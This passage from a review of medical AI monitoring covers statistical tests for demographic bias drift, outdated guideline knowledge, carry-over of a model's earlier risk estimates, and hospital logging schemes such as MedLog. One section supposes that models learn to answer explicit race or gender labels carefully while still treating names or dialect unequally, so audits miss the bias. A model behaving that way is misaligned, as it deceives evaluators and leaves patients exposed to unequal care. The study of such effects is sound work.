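If half the patients are women, the overall rate in the last row is still 90%, so only a comparison between the groups would reveal the drift. A gap in January may be correct if sex is a good reason for somewhat different advice, and the tester can still measure whether the gap has changed since then.

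This measure needs more answers than a simple comparison of two dates. Each of the four rates has its own sampling error, and the variances of these errors add up even though the formula subtracts the rates. With $n$ independent answers in each of the four cells (two groups on two dates), the sample-size formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \sum p(1-p)}{\Delta^2},$$

where the sum runs over the four cells. A comparison of one group on two dates has only two terms in the sum. When the rates are all similar, four terms add up to about twice as much as two, so each cell needs about twice as many answers to detect an effect of the same size. There are also twice as many cells, so the total is about four times as large.

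If only the women's rate falls, from 90% to 87%, the sum is $0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.1131 = 0.3831$. Each cell then needs about 3,340 answers, or 13,400 in total. Testing only the women's rate takes about 1,770 answers per date, or 3,540 in total, but it can't show whether the men's rate fell too.

To tell whether the gap has changed between two dates, the tester has to estimate the change itself and its uncertainty. Testing the gap separately on each date and comparing which results are significant can be badly misleading. A gap of two points might narrowly miss significance in January and a gap of three might reach it in June, even though the data give almost no evidence that the gap grew.

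Using the same stories in all four cells helps because differences in how serious they are cancel out. Replicates also help, but they can't replace additional stories.

Young and Matthews made the same calculation, but compared reasoning switched off and on instead of two dates. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned before answering, the difference in opioid offers between Black women and White men rose by 11.3 points, but this increase was not quite significant after correction (p = 0.058). With their 150 answers per cell and rates near 90%, the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is about 14 points or more, even before correcting for several groups.

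Their results also show how one change in a shared reference group could look like four separate changes on a chart that shows only gaps. With names as cues, reasoning lowered DeepSeek's pain-rating gap for Black men by 0.21 points, which was significant after correction. The gaps for Hispanic men, Asian men and Asian women also fell, by 0.15 to 0.16 points. Young and Matthews point out that this pattern appears when the ratings for White men shift and the other groups' ratings don't shift with them.

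### When a test stops finding a gap

A gap that closes over several audit rounds may mean that the model treats the groups more equally, or that the test has stopped detecting unequal treatment. Companies train models to respond carefully to words such as "Black" or "transgender", and a model may learn to give the standard answer when a prompt contains one. Few clinical notes open with a phrase like "a 38-year-old Black woman", so if the model still responds differently to names, dialect or insurance status, the audit will show an improvement that many real patients don't get.

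Young and Matthews suggest that models may have learned to treat explicit labels with care, but they did not test the idea, and the evidence for it is weak. They found that a Black label raised pain ratings in 15 of 17 configurations, by a median of 0.03 points, while Black names raised them in 12 of 17, by a median of 0.02 points, which is a tiny difference. There is better evidence that cues are not interchangeable. Young and Matthews cite a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways.

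Testing several cues side by side would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a label and a set of names both produce a five-point gap in January. If the gap for the label has disappeared by June but the gap for the names hasn't changed, the model has probably learned the label. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) has a suitable design, with ten psychiatric cases in which the patient's race was absent, implied or stated. The tester should use several names per group, so that a reaction to one name isn't mistaken for a reaction to the group.

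Q-Pain has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its cases in training. A model that has memorised an answer may give it to every patient, and the test could then miss bias that the model shows on new cases. Keeping some cases unpublished would make it possible to check for this.

A gap can also disappear because nearly all the answers have become the same. When researchers first used Q-Pain in 2021, GPT-3's probability of refusing pain treatment was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men. Roy and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini's probability of refusal on the postoperative cases at about three in a million. When refusals are that rare, a yes-or-no question can't reveal unequal treatment, even if the doses differ between groups. Nine of the 17 configurations that Young and Matthews ran on Q-Pain had a similar problem because they offered the White male patient an opioid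 at least 95% of the time.

### Repeating an identity audit

Researchers have built several audits that others could repeat, but so far each covers only one round of testing. Gillani and Baig finalized their 3,024 sets of doctors before collecting data, and a tester can run the same sets on a new model with one command. They propose repeating the audit to monitor models over time.

A small pilot suggests that the results could change with newer models. Gillani and Baig gave the first 50 sets to four Claude models, which chose doctors with East Asian names 31% to 36% of the time and those with White names 12% to 19% of the time. The seven models in the main audit showed no clear difference between those two groups. But the pilot doesn't establish a change, because it used only 50 sets and ran inside a coding tool with different settings. The researchers have also archived forecasts of how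 these Claude models would answer all 3,024 sets, which a later run could test.

McCalla and colleagues offer their eating-disorder results as a baseline for tracking bias as models are updated. But when they went back to check whether a small change in temperature affected the diagnoses, Anthropic had retired the two Claude versions in the study, so they could rerun only the other eight configurations. Measuring how the gap changes therefore depends on the replicates stored in the first round.

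In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 12 models. These repeats help measure the instability floor, but they can't show a trend because they come from a single date. Q-Pain comes closer to a time series, since different teams have used it on models from GPT-3 to those of late 2026. But the teams used different prompts, settings and outcomes, so subtracting one team's gap from another's would not measure drift.

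Writing enough varied cases and having clinicians check them would cost far more than collecting the answers, so the price of the answers is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for 37,440 answers from 12 hosted configurations. At that average price, the 13,400 answers in the chest-pain example would cost about $5. Young and Matthews have also published their cases, code and raw answers.

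## Experiments on outdated guidelines and on advice shaped by earlier answers

A model's advice can drift even if nobody updates the model. The advice can become outdated as medicine changes, and earlier answers can affect later ones when they become part of the patient's history. Both processes can be slow, and the tests for unannounced model changes would not detect either.

Medical advice changes quickly. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. In those nine months the editors revised 283 US topics, and 140 of the revisions changed the substance of the clinical advice. Those 140 topics are about two-fifths of the 354 US topics in the study.

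### A patient whose right answer changed

One of these revisions followed the 2025 high blood pressure guideline from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association. It affects people with stage 1 hypertension, a mild form with readings of 130–139 over 80–89. Earlier guidance recommended medication if the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 10%. The new guideline lowers the threshold to 7.5% and uses a different risk calculator.

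Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension whose risk is 8.1% on the old calculator and 8.4% on the new one. Under the earlier guidance, he should change his diet and habits but not take medication yet. Under the new guideline, he should make those changes and also start medication. A chatbot that still tells him to delay medication is giving advice that was correct only under the earlier guidance.

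Suppose a fixed question panel includes this man, and a chatbot recommends medication in 20% of its replies. With invented figures, the scores depend on the answer key as follows:

| | Replies recommending medication | Correct by the old key | Correct by the new key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 20% | 80% | not yet in force |
| After it, same model | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| After it, updated model | 70% | 30% | 70% |

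A tester who kept the old key would see no change in the second row, although guideline concordance has fallen from 80% to 20%. In the third row, the tester would mistake the update's large improvement to the advice for a large decline.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, had experts check MedGUIDE, a 2025 benchmark based on US cancer guidelines. The answers to 92.2% of its liver-cancer questions still agreed with the latest guideline, but only 43.8% of the lung-cancer answers did. The lung-cancer guideline goes through four to six versions a year. When the team trained a small model on current guidelines, its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on lung-cancer staging cases with up-to-date answers, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on MedGUIDE's lung-cancer questions.

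Every panel therefore needs a dated answer key, which records the guideline and version behind each answer and the dates it applied. The tester grades each reply against the version in force when it was given, and stores the replies so they can be regraded later. The key also has to name its source, because sources change at different times. *BMJ Best Practice* still gave the old blood-pressure threshold in December 2025, after the new guideline came out.

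The right advice also depends on the country. For a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% ten-year cardiovascular risk, the US edition recommends a statin, while the international edition follows UK guidance and does not routinely recommend one. If a chatbot gained more users outside the US, its agreement with US guidance could stay the same while more users got advice that was wrong for their country.

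### Simulated guideline changes

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell current advice from outdated advice. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025 and wrote a conflicting version of each by hand to represent outdated advice. These versions changed the patients covered, a diagnostic threshold, the organisation of care, the strength of the recommendation or the treatment.

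A language model then turned each version into 11 patient scenarios. One was neutral, and each of the others added a social or psychological factor, such as the patient's income or a self-diagnosis. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each of the 4,290 scenarios.

GPT-4o endorsed the current advice in 90% of scenarios and the "outdated" advice in 60.5%, so it accepted both of two incompatible recommendations in at least half of the pairs. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B endorsed the current advice in 92% and the outdated advice in 72.2%. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected outdated advice most often, in 80% of scenarios. Wu and colleagues also calculated a conflict ratio, which is the share of pairs in which a model endorsed both versions, out of those in which it endorsed at least one. The average ratio across the models was highest for changes in the organisation of care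 (55%) and in treatment (53%).

These results are weaker evidence about outdated knowledge than they seem. Wu and colleagues invented the "outdated" versions, so some may never have been standard care anywhere. A model that agrees too readily with plausible statements would score the same as one that had learned old guidelines. In their November 2025 version, Wu and colleagues renamed the benchmark from DriftMedQA to ConflictMedQA and presented it as a test of conflicting knowledge, which fits the design better.

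The team also tried two remedies. With retrieval, software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, in this case from a store of the 195 current recommendations. With preference fine-tuning, further training teaches the model to prefer the current version of each pair. Retrieval made every model they tried it on endorse current advice more often, but it made two small models more likely to accept both versions:

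| Conflict ratio | No remedy | Retrieval | Retrieval and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 70% | 26% |

Fine-tuning alone barely helped Llama-3-8B, lowering its ratio to 43%. The combination worked best on all three small models that received it. But the conditions were very favourable, because the training pairs used the same recommendations that the scenarios tested, and the retrieval store held every right answer. The experiment doesn't show how such a system would handle a guideline its makers had not yet added.

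### Real revisions and training cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tests its effect with 363 multiple-choice questions based on the differences between two versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guidelines, dated 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training text ends before June 2023, did significantly worse than the models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 90%.

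The paper concludes that fresher training data, not just model size, explains the gain. That is plausible, but the models with later cutoffs are also generally more capable, and Llama 3.3 70B is more than five times as large as Llama 2 13B. COVID-19 treatment was probably also discussed far more widely than most guideline changes, which would make it unusually easy to learn.

For a broader test, Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about real guideline revisions across medicine (*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, 2026). Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, even among those published well before a model's training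 cutoff, with no sharp break at the cutoff itself.

The likely reason is that new advice takes years to spread through the text that models learn from. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found some support for this in the published training text of the model OLMo 2. Titles of older reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, tended to appear there more often than titles of newer ones.

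The same team asked eight models 512 questions on which Cochrane reviewers had changed their verdict, such as whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. Between 32% and 41% of the answers matched the old verdict. Random guessing would have matched it about a third of the time, because there were only three possible verdicts.

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that GPT-4o sometimes followed recommendations published after its release, because the recommended action did not always require new knowledge. A model's published cutoff date therefore does not reliably show which guidelines it follows. The only way to find out is to ask the model questions about the specific changes.

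Asking the model whether its advice is current is unlikely to help. Guan, Jin and colleagues took pairs of old and new recommendations and asked GPT-5 whether each recommendation was valid, repeating the question for each year from 2000 to 2026. It switched from the old to the new at about the right year for only 3.6% of the pairs. For 78%, its answers changed back and forth with no consistent pattern.

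### Whether web search solves the problem

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, which could in principle keep an old model's advice up to date. In tests so far, search has reduced outdated advice but not eliminated it.

Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 scenarios about advice that had changed in *BMJ Best Practice* and gave them to seven of Google's Gemini models. Without search or supplied text, the models' plans followed the new advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, while putting the revised text in the prompt added 15.0. When the researchers put the old text in the prompt instead, every model did worse than with no text, so a search that returns an outdated page can make a model's advice worse.

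This experiment used a simple search, with one batch of queries per case, and models from Google's smaller Flash and Flash Lite lines. A product that searches repeatedly and checks dates might do better. But the more elaborate search tools Guan, Jin and colleagues tested gave mixed results. One raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 points, and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure they examined, the system found the right guideline but also collected other pages, which they think conflicted with it.

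Models can give wrong or incomplete advice even when they are shown the updated evidence. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 real revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change 98.0% of the time. Clinicians could rely on 91.6% of its answers being correct, but only 77.9% included everything that had changed.

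Some of the omissions are harmless, such as omitting a minor qualification. Two clinicians checked 300 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and judged 144 of them incomplete and 61 of those also clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not measurably increase the share of complete answers.

Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when it had added a new one. A panel made up mostly of new drugs and tests could therefore make a model seem more up to date than it is.

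### When a model receives its own earlier judgement

Researchers usually test medical advice in a fresh conversation, but patients and hospitals increasingly use systems that keep a history. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of including the model's previous assessment in that history.

They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a breathing machine. The other half were matched to them by age, sex and type of unit. At up to four times in the first 24 hours, a model estimated the probability that the patient would need the machine within the next day. It did this in two ways:

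1. In the independent condition, it received only the patient's measurements up to that time.
2. In the longitudinal condition, it received the same measurements and its own previous assessment, with an instruction to keep or revise it.

The main model was Qwen3-8B, run without randomness so that only the earlier assessment could make its two estimates differ. Across 4,580 comparisons, estimates made with the earlier assessment averaged 9.5 percentage points higher than those made without it. Including the assessment moved the estimate further from the actual outcome in 46.2% of cases and closer in 30.3%, and raised the average error by 3.6 points. The results were almost the same in a second set of 2,000 patients, where the outcome was the use of drugs to support blood pressure.

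All eight models in the study, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, made larger errors on average when given their earlier assessments than when not. The increases ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 points, and larger models were not always less affected than smaller ones in the same family.

The upward shift probably explains part of the harm. At most half of the assessments came within a day of the patient needing the machine, so raising every estimate would increase the error at least as often as it reduced it. The models were also poor at this task to begin with. In either condition, Qwen3-8B ranked a patient who would need the machine above one who would not only about 54% of the time. A model that used the evidence better might depend less on its previous answer. The study included no leading commercial models.

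A second experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's measurements fixed and replaced the earlier assessment with an invented risk of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising this number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points, or about three points for every ten-point increase.

The models also responded more strongly to bad news than to good news. Adding strong signs of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45.2 points on average, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 25.6. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how far each estimate could still move up or down, but it reversed for slight changes in the signs. In repeated assessments, a high estimate could therefore be slow to come down as a patient recovers.

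Telling Qwen3-8B to assess the current evidence first left its average error unchanged, and warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong slightly increased the error. The researchers then kept a history-based estimate only if the patient's measurements had clearly moved in the same direction. This rule kept just 5.6% of these estimates, and the results were still no better on average than assessing each patient afresh.

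### How carry-over could hide or slow a change

The experiment covers one step at a time, but a simple calculation shows what could happen over several. Suppose each new estimate $r_t$ is a weighted average of the estimate from current evidence alone, $i_t$, and the previous estimate:

$$r_t = 0.7\,i_t + 0.3\,r_{t-1}.$$

The weight of 0.3 matches the three points in ten that Zeng and Zhang measured. The formula leaves out the general upward shift, and nobody has tested whether the weight stays the same over many steps.

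An isolated error of 10 points would add 3 points to the next estimate, 0.9 to the one after and 0.3 to the third. Carry-over of this size would therefore let a single error fade, but it would also delay the effects of a real change. If a model update lowered the estimate from current evidence by 10 points, a new patient would get the whole reduction immediately. A patient with a history would get a reduction of 7 points at the first assessment, 9.1 at the second and 9.7 at the third. In a clinic with many returning patients, an abrupt update could look like gradual drift.

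A fixed question panel that starts a fresh conversation for every case would detect the full ten-point change on the first day but miss both the delay and any lasting difference between new and returning patients. To measure these, the tester needs a second version of each case that includes an earlier answer.

### Routes from one consultation to many

Chat memory is the most direct way for earlier answers to shape later advice. If a chatbot stores "probably anxiety" after a first conversation about chest pain, that phrase could influence its advice when the pain returns a month later. The effect on one patient is limited, but a tendency in the chatbot's first answers would carry over to every patient with a stored history.

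AI-written notes could carry one model's judgements into another model's advice. A model that summarises a visit may include its own estimate of risk, and another company's model may later use the note without any sign that the estimate came from a machine. The notes would remain after the first model was replaced, so its estimates could continue to influence patients' care for years.

The third route is through clinicians. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The physicians answered four questions about the case, received GPT-4's advice, and could then change their answers. Before seeing the advice, only 12% made the right triage decision, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.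 Another 62% preferred a stress test within two to three days.

After the AI's advice, the average score on the four questions rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Physicians were randomly assigned to one of the two patients, but all of them received the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to answer.

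The trial also incidentally recorded a change in the advice. The researchers generated GPT-4's triage answer in April 2023, and repeated prompts gave similar answers until August. When they tried again in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. No physician in the trial saw that later advice. If they had seen it and followed it as readily as the original answer, it would have confirmed the mistake most of them had already made.

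Clinicians do reject some bad advice. In a smaller study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases and revised them after seeing a Gemini model's recommendations. The share of plans that followed guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and only 3% of plans got worse. One physician rejected a suggestion to start thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. But the physicians left only 7.5% of their plans unchanged for specialist cases, compared with 22.1% for ordinary clinic cases, so drift in advice may have the most influence on doctors working outside their expertise. This study had no comparison group either.

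The evidence for the separate links is uneven:

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A model's earlier estimate changes its next one | Shown | Intensive-care records, with small and medium-sized models |
| Chat memory changes later advice to patients | Inferred | The same mechanism, untested in consumer products |
| One model's notes change another model's advice | Inferred | Invented earlier estimates had an effect, but the study used no clinical notes |
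| Clinicians change decisions after AI advice | Shown | Simulated cases, mostly with good advice |
| Patients' chatbot advice changes what doctors do | Shown | Real visits, in the *Directional AI Advice* experiment |
| Those decisions change a later model's advice | Inferred | No study has followed the whole loop |

The last link is the hardest to test. If doctors made fewer emergency referrals because a model advised against them, the records would look the same as if the doctors had decided to do so on their own. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know which notes a model drafted and which decisions clinicians made after seeing its advice.

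## What records from deployed systems show

Tracing how AI advice affects later care requires a record of who used a model, what it wrote and what happened next. Some hospitals and researchers now keep such records. They contain questions from real patients and clinicians in their own words, which a fixed question panel can only imitate, and some include outcomes. But they rarely include the correct answer, so they are more useful for detecting a change than for judging whether it was good.

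### What a log adds and what it lacks

The group of people using a deployed model can change abruptly. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users gave Scout over 11 months. Duke University's health system built Scout for searching patient records. In the 302 days before Duke opened it to the whole health system in July 2026, 867 people used it for the first time, and in the next 29 days another 1,768 did. Scout answers questions about one patient's chart and doesn't recommend treatment, so its log is not evidence about medical advice.

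The input also changed between May and July, as Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire history and replaced it with a two-year window. The old option had accounted for 31.7% of tasks in May. A question about past illnesses could therefore get a different answer in August even if the model was the same.

Yeh and colleagues did not re-evaluate the quality of Scout's answers. They could not have done so from their log alone, because someone would still have had to work out what the model should have written. In clinical settings, the information needed to work that out often comes late or never, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025). If a chatbot tells a patient to stay at home, the company may not find out whether the patient recovered, went to another hospital or died.

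Logs also don't show what last month's model would have told this month's patient, and few people ask exactly the same question twice. Scout's users, for example, wrote 46,485 distinct prompts. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when data that a system produces as a by-product can support claims about its quality. To detect drift, a tester must at least be able to calculate from the records how often comparable patients received the same advice at different times.

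*Directional AI Advice*, the experiment in which patients consulted a chatbot before seeing a doctor, shows how to calculate an advice rate from free text. The researchers recorded which of four clinical topics came up in each of 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits. For each topic discussed, they coded whether the chatbot recommended the treatment or test and whether it raised any caution against it. Repeating that coding each month would produce a time series of advice rates.

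### MedLog's nine fields

Hospitals need to record the same things in the same way if they want to compare results. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a shared format called MedLog, modelled on the system logs that computers have long used to record events. By June 2026 they had tried it in four places, according to Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026). Every use of a model creates one record with nine fields:

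| Field | What it holds | Use in detecting drift |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, event number and MedLog version | Puts answers in order and links the steps of one task |
| Model | Model, version and any databases it searched | Helps separate updates from other causes |
| User | The person or software that called the model | Reveals changes in who is asking |
| Target | The patient or claim that the output concerns | Links an answer to the patient's age, sex and history |
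| Inputs | Prompt, instructions and data | Reveals changes in case mix and wording |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Retrieved passages, reasoning traces, confidence scores | Reveals changes in the sources behind an answer |
| Outputs | What the patient or clinician saw | Gives the advice rate |
| Outcomes | What clinicians did and what happened to the patient | Helps show whether a change was harmful |
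| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | Points to answers worth reviewing |

The software creates a record when the model starts work and adds to it later, so even failed requests have a record, and a hospital can add an outcome weeks afterwards. If the provider updates the model without labeling the update, the update won't appear in the model field.

Storing everything is expensive, so MedLog allows hospitals to keep full detail during pilots and after major updates, and only a sample at other times. They can choose the sample at random or keep the records that a risk rule flags. They can also keep summaries for a long time and delete the details sooner.

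Keeping fewer records can make drift harder to find. If a hospital keeps only risky answers, it can't calculate how common they are. A simple remedy is to keep every flagged answer plus a random 2% of the rest, and to count each randomly chosen answer 50 times. Deleting old answers is worse, because nobody can grade them again.

### What the four MedLog pilots found

Only the San Diego pilot involved a language model:

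| Place | Task of the AI system | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warning of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicting severe tetanus from a wearable sensor | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answering questions about patients' notes for sepsis quality reports (Llama 3.1 8B) | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicting missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

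In the Bern log, patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours had an average predicted risk of 0.18 when their last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model was partly using a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried, so a doctor could have mistaken a falling score for recovery. The developers had looked for this effect earlier and found it minor, but their analysis excluded periods with missing measurements, where the effect was strongest.

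The Bern team also tracked the gap in the model's performance between women and men over time. For circulatory failure, the chance that the model ranked a patient who would deteriorate above one who would not was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. The team calculated this gap for successive 18-day periods and fed it into a CUSUM chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence of a change. The gap peaked at 0.311 in early February 2026 and briefly set off the chart's warning. Noori and colleagues think small sample sizes probably caused the spike, which is plausible because the pilot had only 64 women, about ten per period.

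The tetanus model kept raising alerts while patients were recovering, probably because its training data contained few recovering patients. That pilot included 14 men and one woman, so it couldn't compare the sexes. The New York model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so an error this large would barely change an overall average. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments, compared with 5.9% of appointments at other times.

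The San Diego system queried Llama with each question seven times and took the majority answer. On average, two answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time, which implies an instability floor of about 4.6% on real patients' notes. The floor depended on how much interpretation the question required. Agreement was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant but 86.4% on whether the notes described an infection. The team saw no evidence of a shift over the three months, but with only 60 patients they could have detected only a large one.

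### Monitoring that leads to action at Stanford

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care writes monitoring plans for its AI systems. Each plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. The measures cover system integrity (whether the software runs properly), performance (whether its output is still accurate as medical practice changes) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients).

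One of the deployed systems is a language model that screens hospital inpatients for hospice care. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the Stanford paper, the hospital reviewed all three kinds of measure after a pilot and then expanded the screen's use. The summary also lists who is responsible for each kind of measure:

| Kind of measure | Examples | People responsible |
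|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Outages, delays, errors | Data and operations engineers |
| Performance | Accuracy against cases that people have labelled, drift | Data scientists and clinical informatics staff |
| Impact | Use by staff, feedback, effect on care | Business analysts and the service's owner |

Reviews take place monthly, quarterly or yearly, and a drift check for the hospice screen would fit easily into that schedule. Each month, a data scientist could review the share of inpatients the screen flags, separately by age group and diagnosis. If the share changed, clinicians would reread a sample of flagged and unflagged charts to decide whether the patients or the screen had changed.

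OwnYourAI also mentions an acceptance band of 75–125% for performance. If that means 75–125% of the expected value, a fall in emergency advice from 90% to 87% would be well within it. The band might be suitable for deciding whether to retire a system, but detecting gradual drift requires a much finer measure.

Many hospitals do less than Stanford. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those had no continuous check for drift. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, a senior clinician in charge of informatics recalls that the hospital monitored nothing about five years earlier and started by checking each model once a year.

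### Pooling errors across tasks

Hospitals use the same language model for many tasks, and each task may produce too few errors to reveal a trend. Kellogg and colleagues therefore propose capability-based monitoring, in which hospitals track the skills that tasks share instead of tracking each task separately. In their example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from conversations and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally find information missing in all three. They discover only after combining the reports that the omissions occur when the input is too long, and they fix all three tasks by shortening it.

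With invented numbers, suppose that reviewers check 2,000 documents per task each month and that the omission rate rises from 1% to 1.6%. A coin-toss test of whether the omissions split evenly between the months gives these p-values:

| | Omissions, first month | Omissions, second month | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 20 | 32 | 0.13 |
| All three tasks | 60 | 96 | 0.005 |
| All three tasks, but only Spanish-language documents get worse | 60 | 69 | 0.48 |
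| The Spanish-language documents alone | 3 | 12 | 0.035 |

In the last two rows, the omission rate for the 300 Spanish documents rises from 1% to 4%, but pooling all 6,000 documents almost completely hides the increase.

Kellogg and colleagues include equity among the things to monitor, and they recommend comparing every other measure across patient groups. A hospital could therefore pool data across tasks while keeping patient groups separate, with Spanish-language omissions from all three tasks in one series and English-language omissions in another. This only works if the tasks share a fault, and the researchers accept that very risky uses, such as treatment recommendations that no clinician checks, need individual monitoring. No trial has tested their proposal yet, so it is unknown how often pooling would find real faults earlier.

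### Health conversations tracked over three years

Companies hold the largest records of health conversations, but they publish little about how the advice changes. A study of Microsoft's Copilot covered more than 500,000 health conversations and found that about one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions. It described what people asked and left the safety of the answers for later work.

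The best public record of medical AI advice over time comes from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories and asked for their age and gender. The histories run from December 2022 to February 2026 and contain 15,555 health conversations from 754 people. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers called a conversation high-risk if its lowest-scoring reply got 3 or less.

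By that measure, 20.6% to 26.3% of the health conversations in each country were high-risk. The share rose across successive main models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2:

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 came in between and were nearly indistinguishable. The GPT-5.2 figures rest on only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

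One judge graded all the conversations, so a change of judge can't explain the rise. The same ordering appeared after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question. It also appeared among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, with high-risk shares of 19.0% and 27.8%. But a person's questions may become more serious over time, and only people who had used ChatGPT early could donate GPT-3.5 conversations.

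The scoring rule could also produce much of the rise, because each conversation is scored by its worst reply and longer conversations have more chances to include a low-scoring one. If every reply had an independent 4% chance of a low score, 18.5% of five-reply conversations and 27.9% of eight-reply conversations would be high-risk. That difference is almost exactly the one found among the 240 people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list longer conversations among the possible causes. The share of individual replies with low scores would help show how much of the rise comes from conversation length.

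No clinicians graded the replies, and the researchers had no information on outcomes. One researcher read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one, which suggests that the judge raised few false alarms. But nobody checked how many dangerous replies it had missed. The researchers claim only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. OpenAI's report of a 71% fall in flagged factual problems doesn't contradict this, because a reply can be factually correct and still fail to send someone to a doctor. Failure to send someone to a doctor was a fault in 56 of the 128 conversations.

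### Separating a change in advice from a change in case mix

The type of question affected these scores far more than the user's age or gender. Depending on the country, 39.8% to 47.7% of conversations about managing a condition were high-risk, compared with 7.9% to 11.9% of those asking for general health information. If ten percentage points of conversations shifted from general information to managing conditions, the overall high-risk share would rise by about three or four points, even if the model answered each kind of question exactly as before.

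*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of real chat histories, found that people used ChatGPT for more sensitive topics over time, including health and mental health. The variety of topics per person also increased markedly after the release of GPT-4o. A new model can therefore change both what people ask and how it answers at the same time.

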